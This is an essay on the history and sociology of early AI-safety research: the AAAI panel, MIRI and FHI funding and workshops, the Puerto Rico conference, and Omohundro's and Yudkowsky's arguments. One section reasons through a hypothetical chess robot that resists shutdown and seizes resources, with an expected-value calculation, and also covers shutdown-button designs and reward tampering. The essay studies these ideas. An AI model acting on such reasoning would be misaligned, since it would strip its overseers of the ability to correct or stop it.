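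David Waltz's subgroup discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does something expensive that nobody foresaw, and how people will be affected by machines that appear to care about them but feel nothing. Horvitz had built a program that asked patients about their symptoms and responded with sympathy. When a mother said that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." The subgroup recommended involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, though the panel had recruited almost none.

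The New York Times reported that the researchers had discussed the threat to jobs from self-driving cars, software assistants and household robots, though the interim report does not mention jobs. They also believed that robots able to kill without human control either existed or soon would. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University arrived thinking that the best-known predictions about superhuman machines were badly wrong, but he left wanting to speak out, chiefly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

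### Replies and second thoughts

A LessWrong member who came across the panel's interim report complained that AAAI had published nothing to justify the scientists' lack of concern. Another member emailed McAllester to ask whether anyone had yet shared the reasons. McAllester answered that many people had supported the wording, but that he would not dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades and was trying his very hardest to make it happen.

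This is a remarkable statement from the chair of the subgroup on loss of control, and it suggests that the report's "overall" scepticism covered a fairly wide range of opinion. Horvitz also admitted to mixed feelings in a radio interview. He thought expecting one of his virtual receptionists to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a jumbo jet, but he would not call the Singularity ridiculous.

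The full explanation never seems to have appeared. A 2012 book on the Singularity reprinted the interim report with its promise of a final one still in place. AAAI's page on the panel has only the chairs' report, some slides and the newspaper article.

The book also printed comments by Itamar Arel and Vernor Vinge on *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012). Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought the report reflected disappointment that no great breakthrough had come. He argued that one might still come fairly soon, and that researchers should start asking how long people would be able to control the result. He wrote that dismissing the possibility could be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's reply was much gentler than Arel's and much less gloomy than his own 1993 paper. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and computers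 was important, and expected more and more people to become involved, "mostly for happy reasons".

*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a programme at Stanford University that grew out of the panel and was to publish a study every five years. It lists 18 topics, including the effect of AI on jobs, its use in persuading voters, and the loss of control of AI systems. On the last of these, Horvitz asked whether it was possible, how it might happen and what research would make it less likely. He still expected missed opportunities to use AI to matter more than the dangers, because delays in adopting it in fields such as health care lead to deaths.

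Selman described a bigger change of mood in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. In 2009, he recalled, most of the panel thought AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings came from outside AI, and the members found them alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently.

Selman's account is a little more favorable to the panel than its own report, which had proposed telling people that the radical outcomes were unlikely. His remark about outsiders also suggests that the members may have doubted the warnings because of who made them. But they also had technical reasons for doubt, and Selman's slides do not show how much each factor contributed.

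Selman gave mostly technical reasons for the change. Machines were beginning to see and hear, so researchers could now connect their planning and reasoning programs to the real world. For decades, they had built those programs on the assumption that somebody would supply the sensory information. Much of the progress came from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. Selman admitted that researchers had not predicted its success and that many had given up on neural networks. Arel, in his reply to the panel, had named deep learning as one of the promising results of studying the brain.

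Researchers still did not agree on what to do. Selman thought they might unite behind a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but saw little hope of restricting the underlying technologies, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomous systems. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as behavioural limits that engineers could prove a system would stay within, or a separate AI program to monitor the first.

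## Who was hired, funded and invited as the subject became a research field?

By the time Selman spoke in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the Singularity Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had been paying people to think about superhuman machines for years. Both institutes were small and had started with very little money, so a few donors and hires could greatly affect who worked on the subject.

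### The Singularity Institute's staff and donors

For its first few years, the Singularity Institute mainly supported Yudkowsky's own research. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong member's study of the institute's tax filings, reports a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004. Yudkowsky received research grants until 2005 and a salary from 2006. Large donations also began in 2006, with $100,000 from Peter Thiel. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of that year's donations. The member who studied the filings had expected many small gifts from futurism enthusiasts instead.

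The institute didn't have enough in reserve to survive a year without donations. In 2009 it reported a theft of $118,803, almost as much as Thiel had given two years earlier.

In February 2011 the institute described its costs to GiveWell (2011), an organisation that evaluates charities. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer about $50,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month, bringing the total to roughly $400,000 a year. All fellows received room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. These terms suit students better than established researchers with families, and the institute recruited its fellows from among graduate and undergraduate students.

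Few of the senior staff had pursued academic careers. Their biographies appear in *The Future of AI* (2015), a Future of Life Institute booklet about the people invited to Puerto Rico. Vassar had worked in molecular biology and nanoscale physics, founded start-ups and taught in an inner-city school. Luke Muehlhauser, who took over in 2011, had led a team that installed business software in Los Angeles. Nate Soares, a research fellow, had degrees in computer science and economics and had worked at Google.

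The institute still tried to reach academics. In 2009 its fellows and staff presented papers at conferences on computing and philosophy in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. One paper, by Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, was called "Which Consequentialism? Machine Ethics and Moral Divergence".

Most of MIRI's large donors whose occupations we know made their money in software, the industry many LessWrong readers also came from. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names or describes the twelve who have given at least $500,000 since 2000. Five were cryptocurrency investors or developers. Three others were Thiel's foundation, the developer of a video codec, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped write Skype. According to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, Thiel's foundation gave $1,627,000, and Tallinn's total, including matching funds, had reached $1,631,447 by April 2026.

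Thiel and Tallinn chose to support an institute where Yudkowsky had a large say in choosing the research topics. Nothing in tax filings or donor lists suggests that either donor chose the topics himself, but these records show only the size of a gift, not what the donor wanted in return.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom's institute had the prestige of being at Oxford. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on the institute's history, Ough (2025) writes that Bostrom took a first degree in philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI, then did postgraduate study in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. By 2003 he was a research fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He already knew James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and written more than 100 books, including one on how computers would change the world.

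In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it went to founding the Future of Humanity Institute and funding a few people for three years. The institute's staff liked to say that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner by talking about existential risk, but Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

Bostrom told Ough that he had looked for "brainpower especially", along with a willingness to work where no clear method existed yet. The early hires included Anders Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology. Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler had all been extropians, so old contacts from the mailing list were now colleagues at Oxford. The institute belonged to a philosophy faculty, but most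 of these people had at least as much training in science or computing as in philosophy.

In the early years, the institute's staff worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly with money from the European Union. They also studied how to copy a brain into a computer, and Bostrom co-edited a book on global catastrophes. In the early 2010s, as machine learning improved, they largely gave up enhancement and turned to AI. Bostrom had been writing a book on catastrophic risks, and its chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg, Ord and Drexler stayed until the institute closed, so a change of senior staff does not explain the change of subject.

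The institute remained small. In November 2012 it had seven full-time researchers, more than ever before, according to *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a LessWrong post based on letters from two of its staff. When Martin's money ran out is unclear, because the Oxford Martin School has given two dates. *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, but *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015.

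By 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute had found much richer supporters. Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures promised up to £13.3 million, the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. But the institute reports on its website that the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds from 2020. The institute closed in April 2024.

### The workshops on logic and decision theory

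The Singularity Institute ran its last Summit in 2012 and held its first research workshop that November. It became MIRI a few months later. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the participants in seven workshops up to May 2014, most of them about a week long. Six took place in Berkeley and one in Oxford.

The most common problem was how a machine could trust an improved version of itself. Suppose a machine acts only after proving, in some formal system, that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that will follow the same rule. Before building it, the machine has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both machines use the same formal system, the first machine has to accept, for every statement X, that if the system proves X, then X is true.

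Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. Under the theorem, a system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. A system that proved this for every X could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. The machine can fully trust only successors that use a weaker system than its own, so each generation would be weaker than the last. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

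The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. At the first workshop, four people tried to get round this obstacle with probabilities. They proved that a machine could hold correct beliefs about its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, though not exactly. The proof showed that a suitable set of probabilities exists but gave no way to calculate it, so nobody could have built the machine.

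A three-week workshop in April 2013 led to a paper on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two copies of such a program will cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let C be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy". Anyone who reads the code can prove that if C has a proof, then C is true, because finding a proof is what makes the program cooperate. By Löb's theorem, C therefore has a proof, and the programs cooperate because they find it.

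So the same theorem that prevents a machine from trusting its successor also makes cooperation possible. The result is elegant, but it requires programs to have complete access to each other's code, which two rival companies would be unlikely to allow.

The main result of the third workshop, in July 2013, was negative. The participants considered a machine that learns mathematical statements of the form "every number passes this test" from examples and becomes certain of the true ones. They proved that such a machine can end up assigning zero probability to true statements of the more complicated form "for every number there is another with some property". The claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart has this second form.

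Thirty-five people filled the 68 places at these seven workshops. Yudkowsky attended all seven, while Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, and Benya Fallenstein of Bristol University attended five each. At their first workshop, 25 of the 35 were affiliated with universities and five with Google. The other five were Yudkowsky, three independent researchers, and one person from a Swiss AI institute. MIRI gives no biographies, so under this report's rules the share of women is unknown.

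The workshops also helped MIRI find staff. By May 2015 it had hired Fallenstein, Soares and Patrick LaVictoire, who had all first come as visitors. Two other participants, Christiano and Jan Leike, later spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute and then helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers.

The topics on MIRI's list would have suited a mathematics department. They are about how a machine can reason about itself, its successors and other machines, whatever its goals are. None of the summaries mentions whose values the machine should have.

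### Who was invited to Puerto Rico?

The Future of Life Institute was less than a year old when it organised the conference in San Juan. Its five founders were Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics. Tallinn, the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge paid for the event. The organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission.

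The booklet contains 77 biographies. The table classifies people by their main work as described in their biography. It lists founders of AI companies under AI and groups psychologists with brain scientists. Staff of institutes for AI risk or existential risk have their own row because their work doesn't fit an established discipline. Bostrom, Ord and Huw Price, the Cambridge centre's co-founder, count as philosophers. A person counts as a woman if their biography uses female pronouns.

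| Main work | People | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI, computing and statistics | 31 | 5 |
| Institutes for AI risk or existential risk | 11 | 2 |
| Technology business and investment | 8 | 2 |
| Philosophy and ethics | 7 | 1 |
| Economics, management and finance | 6 | 0 |
| Brain sciences and psychology | 4 | 1 |
| Physics and nanotechnology | 4 | 0 |
| Law | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **77** | **11** |

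Some of these choices are debatable. Owain Evans, for example, was a doctoral student in a philosophy department but worked on software for reasoning about probabilities. Counting everyone with a background in philosophy would raise the total from seven to about eleven. The lawyers were Ryan Calo, David Vladeck and Kent Walker, Google's general counsel. No biography describes its subject as a sociologist, anthropologist or historian, or lists a current workplace outside North America and Europe.

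The booklet is an imperfect record of who attended. The caption to the group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names seven people who have no biography in the booklet, including the writer Sam Harris. Five people who do have biographies are missing from the photograph and may not have attended.

Women made up 14% of the people in the booklet, twice their share at the Summits of 2006 to 2011 and half their share on the AAAI panel. Among the people in AI, computing and statistics, five were women, or 16%. A share of 20% to 25% would have meant six to eight women, so the gap is too small to support a firm conclusion.

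At least eleven of the 77 worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, more than the economists and lawyers combined. The scientific organising committee had eleven members, nine of whom were AI researchers or founders of DeepMind. The other two were Tegmark and Erik Brynjolfsson, who studied the economics of information technology at MIT.

The economists and lawyers were 12% of the people in the booklet but gave five of the 17 scheduled talks. There were four main sessions of three hours each. One covered the economy and another covered law and ethics. The other two covered how and when someone might create human-level AI, and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Heather Roff, who studied the ethics of autonomous weapons, was the only one of the eleven women to give a talk, although the AI researcher Francesca Rossi sat on a panel and on the organising committee.

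### Familiar faces and new ones

Of these 77 people, 17 had taken part in the earlier debate as speakers at the Singularity Summit. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, which runs to 2011, includes 15 of them: Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Vassar, Tallinn, Tegmark, Robin Hanson, Vernor Vinge, Wendell Wallach, Neil Jacobstein, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Christof Koch, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Dileep George. Muehlhauser and Stuart Armstrong spoke at the 2012 Summit. Koch is not in the photograph, so he may not have attended the meeting where it was taken.

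Five others had sat on the AAAI panel: Selman, Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and David Parkes. Eight of the 77 had been to a MIRI workshop by May 2014, including Yudkowsky and Armstrong, who had also spoken at Summits. In all, 28 of the 77 (36%) had taken part in a Summit, the AAAI panel or a MIRI workshop.

Some of the other 49 already knew the subject. Katja Grace was a researcher at MIRI, and János Kramár had been a visiting fellow there in 2010. Bill Hibbard was on the list ten years after the machine ethics symposium rejected his paper. But as a group, the 49 differed from the 28 who had been at the earlier venues. They included all three lawyers and five of the six people in economics, management and finance. Nine of them were women, compared with two of the 28.

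Four regulars of the extropian list, Bostrom, Sandberg, Hanson and Yudkowsky, were now discussing the same questions with Google's general counsel and the president of AAAI. Vinge and Yudkowsky sat on the intelligence explosion panel, which followed talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk. Nobody from the Singularity Institute had been on the AAAI panel in 2009.

Contacts made at the Summits may have mattered as much as the talks. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit, and Thiel, one of its founders, soon invested in their company, DeepMind. This sequence suggests that the Summit helped DeepMind find an early investor, but the speaker list doesn't show who introduced whom, or whether Thiel would have invested anyway. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and a year later Hassabis, Legg and their co-founder Mustafa Suleyman held three of the eleven seats on the Puerto Rico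 organising committee.

Tallinn's role is better documented. By 2015 he had spoken at a Summit, given money to both older institutes, co-founded two new ones and helped pay for the conference. A count of participants does not reflect these different roles, because it gives him the same weight as a doctoral student.

### The letter and the research priorities

The conference led to an open letter whose signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a document giving examples of what to study. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, reported that more than 8,000 people had signed. We can't tell from that total how many of them worked on AI. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity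 Institute. Kramár and Richard Mallah, who ran AI research at a software company, contributed heavily to the first draft.

The document has a short-term and a long-term part. The questions below paraphrase some of its examples.

| Heading | Short-term question | Long-term question |
|---|---|---|
| Economic impact | Which jobs will machines take over first, and what should governments do about it? | No heading |
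| Law and ethics | Who is liable when a self-driving car causes an accident? | No heading |
| Verification | Can engineers prove that a system meets its specification? | Can they still do so after it has modified itself many times? |
| Validity | Does a system that meets its specification do what people want? | How could a powerful system learn human values? |
| Security | How can engineers keep attackers out? | Could they confine a dangerous system? |
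| Control | When should a vehicle hand control back to a person? | How can people switch off a system that has a reason to prevent it? |

Economics and law appear only in the short-term part, and the long-term part has only technical headings. People who understood labour markets and liability had helped to set the agenda for the next few years, but the agenda for superhuman machines looked much more like MIRI's.

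Verification and validity are easy to confuse. Verifying a system means proving a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ". Russell and colleagues point out that a system with such a proof can still go wrong, either because the environment doesn't satisfy φ or because ψ is the wrong thing to ask for. As an example of the second problem, they describe a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Its owner should have asked for a clean floor. Nobody can prove that a specification captures what people want, because what people want has no formal definition to check it against.

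Russell and colleagues took up machine values in their long-term discussion of validity. They doubted that anyone could write human values down in full. Even a utility function that covered an entire body of law was far out of reach, and it would work badly because lawmakers assume that sensible people will interpret their rules. Training a machine with rewards has a different problem, because a capable machine might seize control of the reward signal. They suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what people do and infers which preferences would explain it. This requires some assumption about how rational people are. For instance, a machine that observed a smoker trying to quit might infer that the smoker wanted cigarettes.

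In 2015, Russell and colleagues argued for studying superhuman AI before it existed. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake is a good reason not to be certain that superhuman AI is impossible. The comparison with insurance is weaker, because insurance pays out if the house burns down, whereas research done decades early may turn out to be useless. Their case depended on the research being cheap, and they asked only for a "modest investment".

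Much of the earlier debate survived in the references. Russell and colleagues cite Steve Omohundro's talk at the 2007 Summit for the idea that machines with almost any goal will try to acquire resources. They also cite Good's 1965 paper, Vinge's 1993 paper, *Superintelligence*, six MIRI technical reports from 2014 and the paper on the prisoner's dilemma. Ideas from a Summit and a workshop had reached *AI Magazine*, AAAI's journal, in about eight years.

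Association with respected researchers also affected how the authors presented those ideas. Russell and colleagues described their agenda as a "natural continuation" of the AAAI panel's work, quoted the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and used its request for more research to justify their own. Some people still called the agenda "anti-AI", a label the three authors vigorously rejected.

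### Musk's money

Musk's $10 million soon gave researchers another reason to take an interest. The 37 teams funded in the first round received about $190,000 each on average. That round was more than 20 times as large as the three gifts that had kept the Singularity Institute going in 2007.

Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. This technical focus matched the long-term half of the priorities document. The grants also let computer scientists work on these problems without joining MIRI or moving to Oxford.

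The older institutes also received money. Musk donated to the Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI lists a total of $412,252 from the Future of Life Institute, though some of that may have come from other donors.

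## Did the participants' backgrounds decide which problems came first?

Musk's 2015 grants paid people to work on a list of problems that others had already drawn up. The long-term half of the list was technical, and the people known to have drafted it had technical backgrounds. They may have chosen those problems because of what they had studied, but the match alone doesn't establish that.

We can test this idea by asking whether other problems would have come first if different people had taken part, with the same venues opening in the same years and the same computers and published arguments available.

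On one reading, the answer is obviously yes. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute to work on Friendly AI, and without him there would probably have been no such institute in 2000. The more interesting claim is that training and occupation mattered, and that a group of lawyers or sociologists who had read the same forecasts would have started with different problems.

We can't directly test whether the participants' backgrounds decided which problems came first in the 2000s. The claim that they did is more plausible if groups with different training chose different problems at the same time, or if their solutions clearly depended on the methods of their fields. It is less plausible if people with different training took up the same problem after hearing the same argument, or if people changed problems while their training stayed the same.

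### Why would a chess robot resist its off switch?

Many of the early arguments depend on describing a machine's goal as a utility function, and Steve Omohundro's is the best example. Omohundro had a doctorate in physics and had taught computer science. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improving machines would develop drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. The steps are clearest in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version of the argument from March 2008.

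The example in the talk is a robot that plays chess. Omohundro counted a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however its programmers built it. Such a robot has a strong reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm will help it in every later game. But a careless change that altered its goal would also affect every later game. The robot therefore needs an accurate model of itself and an explicit statement of its goal before it changes anything.

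The next step draws on economics. A robot that plays both chess and checkers has to weigh one against the other, and a utility function lets it do so. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

One of the conditions is that preferences must not be circular. Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $100, this person will pay to go from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, ending up $300 poorer. A rival who notices the circular preferences can profit from them.

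Competition among people or animals tends to remove only the weaknesses that competitors already exploit. Omohundro thought that a machine able to inspect its own design would remove every weakness it had the resources to fix. In the limit, it would behave like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory.

The disturbing conclusions then follow quickly. If the robot's utility function counts games of chess won, the robot will protect that function, because a later version with a different goal would win fewer games. It will also resist being switched off. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and an attempt to block the switch has a one in ten chance of success. The attempt is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 games on average, while allowing the shutdown is worth none. The calculation doesn't include the owner's reasons for switching it off. The robot could also play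 more games with more computers and energy, so it has a reason to take them from people.

Omohundro allowed for some exceptions. Carl Shulman had pointed out to him that a machine might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to a rival, because a believable threat deters attack. A careless programmer might also define a chess robot's goal as a high number in its internal record of wins, and the robot could then increase the number and stop playing chess.

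The argument's weak point is the step from the theorem to the robot, because the theorem places no limit on what a utility function can be about. If we score whatever an agent does as 1 and everything else as 0, any behaviour maximises utility. A robot that always let its owner switch it off could be consistent if it valued obedience more than chess. To reach the alarming result, Omohundro has to assume that builders will give machines goals about outcomes in the world and leave out most of the other things people care about.

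This assumption is plausible, because it is easy to leave something out of a machine's utility function and hard to put it in correctly. Burden and colleagues describe later work by Nate Soares and others on a machine with a shutdown button. If the utility function gives shutdown too low a value, the machine will resist being shut down. If the value is too high, the machine will behave badly to make people press the button. A value that makes the machine exactly indifferent gives it a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they go wrong.

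It is harder to say whether anyone's background explains the argument. The mathematics came from economics, but AI researchers were already using it. Burden and colleagues see the turn to decision theory in early work on AI risk as part of a wider trend in AI towards modelling systems as agents that maximise expected value. David Parkes and Michael Wellman, computer scientists listed as panel members in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote in 2015 that AI researchers aim to build "a synthetic homo economicus". The 2009 panel thus included people who knew Omohundro's mathematics well, yet it was sceptical about large-scale loss of control. The utility function shaped how the futurists stated their problem, but it can't be the whole reason they chose that problem.

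### What people would want if they knew more

In June 2004 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that human beings do not maximise expected utility at all. This raised the question of what goal a machine should have if people have no utility function for it to copy.

Yudkowsky (2004) began his answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

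A very capable machine would apply the same idea to everyone on Earth. It would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky named three obstacles: "spread", when the machine could not predict a person's wishes with confidence; "muddle", when the wishes contradicted one another; and "distance", when the improved person might want something the present one could not understand. If these made the result too chaotic, the machine was supposed to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

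Agreement depended on how strongly and clearly people wanted something, as well as how many wanted it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules within two days, while he was still writing. He decided that they probably belonged to a later stage, and that the machine's first task was to find out what people would want in place of his proposal. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

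His case for including everyone depended on a thought experiment. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such a machine and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt his own values would be no use, but he could tell them to look beyond their present beliefs and include all of humanity. They would want to give him the same advice, so he took it. This resembles an old test in moral philosophy of whether people would still accept a rule if they could not write it to favour themselves.

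The essay has no list of references, and the influence Yudkowsky credits is a science fiction novel, Greg Egan's *Diaspora*. But philosophers had developed similar ideas long before. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he could accurately foresee the consequences of every course open to him. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. Philosophers call these ideal advisor theories. Yudkowsky later borrowed a term from John Rawls, describing the machine's task in *What I Think, If Not Why* as combining humanity's possible "reflective equilibria". A person reaches reflective equilibrium by adjusting moral principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

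Yudkowsky's training, or lack of it, shows in how he wanted to use ideal advisor theories. Railton and Sidgwick were discussing what a person's good consists in, and didn't have to explain how to calculate it. A comment apparently by Yudkowsky on the 2013 LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* illustrates the difference with a chess program. Telling the program to make good moves doesn't help, even if we add that good moves are wise and well informed, because the programmer needs a definition that a computer could apply, at least in principle. Ideal advisor theories appealed to him because they sounded like a procedure in which you add true beliefs to a model of someone's mind, run it for longer and see what it chooses.

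Coherent extrapolated volition was still only the outline of a procedure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, advises against trying it with the first very capable machine, partly because terms such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values. Combining people's wishes is also difficult. Bostrom had suggested a kind of parliament in which delegates for different views bargain. In his original version, if they fail to agree, a delegate picked at random decides everything.

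Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in that rule, according to a 2023 note. Suppose that 99 delegates in 100 would create a good world for everyone, worth +1 to each of the others, while one would create a hell worth −100. For the 99, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so they would give the single delegate almost anything in return for a promise not to create the hell. A specialist in bargaining might have noticed this sooner, which slightly supports the claim about backgrounds.

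Yudkowsky's politics are evidence against the idea that backgrounds decided which problems came first. He had once been a strict libertarian, like many people on the Extropians list, yet he rejected starting with a machine that gave each person their own wish and left everybody else alone, the design a libertarian might be expected to favor. He argued that a collective decision could later set up an individual system, but people living under an individual system could not change its basic rules, so any mistake in them would be permanent. He also worried that a baby's own wishes, however well informed, might not include becoming an adult human being. When a reader objected that his proposal could coerce people, he agreed but did not abandon it.

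The same essay clearly shows one person's influence on the agenda. Yudkowsky thought that choosing a good goal mattered, but that making a machine keep any goal without killing everyone was harder and more urgent, because the designer's intentions would make no difference until someone solved that technical problem. He also thought that arguing about the ideal future was too much fun, so he announced that SL4 subscribers could discuss what the machine might decide only if they donated to the Singularity Institute: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for unlimited discussion until the Singularity. Technical discussion and pointing out problems with the proposal were free.

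The reasoning behind this rule is sound if the forecast is right. But the rule also discouraged subscribers from arguing about what kind of world the machine should create, and lawyers, political theorists or sociologists might well have wanted to discuss that first. We could learn nothing about this from a survey of the list's members.

### Three groups between 2004 and 2009

The table compares futurists, machine ethicists and the members of the AAAI panel, who all discussed intelligent machines within about five years of one another. Of the futurists, it includes only those who wrote or spoke about machine goals, since most Summit talks were about other things.

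| | Futurists on SL4 and at the Summits | Machine ethics symposium, 2005 | AAAI panel, 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backgrounds | Self-taught theory, computing, some philosophy | Philosophy and computing | AI and computing |
| Typical machine | One that redesigns itself and outgrows human control | A robot or adviser with a limited job | Systems in use or expected fairly soon |
| Main problems | Which goal is safe, and how can the machine keep it? | How can a machine follow ethical principles, and can it be a moral agent? | Privacy, misuse, liability and working with people |
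| Source of the right answers | What people would want if they knew more | Ethical theories, experts or ordinary opinion | Further research, with help from ethicists and lawyers |
| Intelligence explosion | The main reason to act | Not in any paper's title | Overall scepticism |

At first sight, this is good evidence for the claim. The three groups faced the same technology, so the technology cannot explain why they chose different problems. The panel must also have known what the others were doing. Horvitz and Selman report that its members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and research on rules for autonomous systems, some of it in the spirit of Asimov's laws, but still recommended shifting attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

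Computer scientists took part in all three groups and worked on different problems in each, so training in computing did not decide which problem came first. Training in philosophy did not decide it either, since Bostrom worried about a machine that would turn the Earth into paperclips, while Thomas Powers, at the symposium, wanted to know whether a machine could follow Kant's ethics.

The groups also had different purposes. According to AAAI, the panel was asked to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" and to consider whether policies should constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. Any committee with those instructions would probably have spent time deciding which fears were exaggerated. The symposium's organisers had also defined their subject before anyone submitted a paper. With only three groups, we cannot separate the effect of the members'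 training from the effects of their instructions and existing beliefs.

### Selection, donors and the state of AI

Selection probably explains most of the futurists' choice of problem. Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up the Singularity Institute because they already wanted to work on Friendly AI, and SL4 was a mailing list for people who already took the Singularity seriously. A sociologist who shared that belief might have joined and asked the same question. Horvitz and Selman's panel is a better test of the influence of background, because AAAI recruited leading researchers rather than people who had campaigned on the subject. But the president who commissioned the panel thought the public's fears needed an answer.

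Reviewers also shape a debate by rejecting papers. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard mentions a second rejected paper on the practical ethical challenges of intelligent machines, by a well-known writer on AI ethics. If he is right, the reviewers turned down papers from at least two people who were ready to discuss such problems. They may have thought the papers weak or off the subject. But the symposium's published list of topics suggests less interest in social questions than there was among the people who wanted to speak.

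Donors' wishes cannot explain where the Friendly AI agenda came from, because Yudkowsky published his proposal in 2004, two years before the Singularity Institute received its first large donations. Donors may still have affected which ideas survived, since an institute that can pay researchers will produce more papers than a mailing list can. Money and topics were more closely linked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where a European Union grant helped pay for early work on human enhancement. It is not known what Thiel and Tallinn wanted from their gifts.

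The weakness of AI at the time explains a different part of the pattern, which is why the early work relied on theory instead of experiments. In 2004 nobody had a machine that could discuss its goals, let alone one that might resist its owner, so there was nothing to run experiments on. Anyone who wanted to study such a machine had to reason about an imaginary one, and decision theory and logic were the obvious tools. Lawyers would have had the same difficulty. But all three groups had equally weak machines, so this cannot explain why they disagreed about what to study.

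The state of AI explains when people changed their minds much better than their backgrounds do. Burden and colleagues date the deep learning revolution to 2012. Before then, the computing power used to train the leading systems had doubled about every two years, and afterwards it doubled in a matter of months. Many AI researchers then began to take the risks more seriously, which Selman attributed mainly to technical progress. They still had the same degrees, and most had much the same jobs, which is strong evidence that background alone did not decide what they thought was worth studying.

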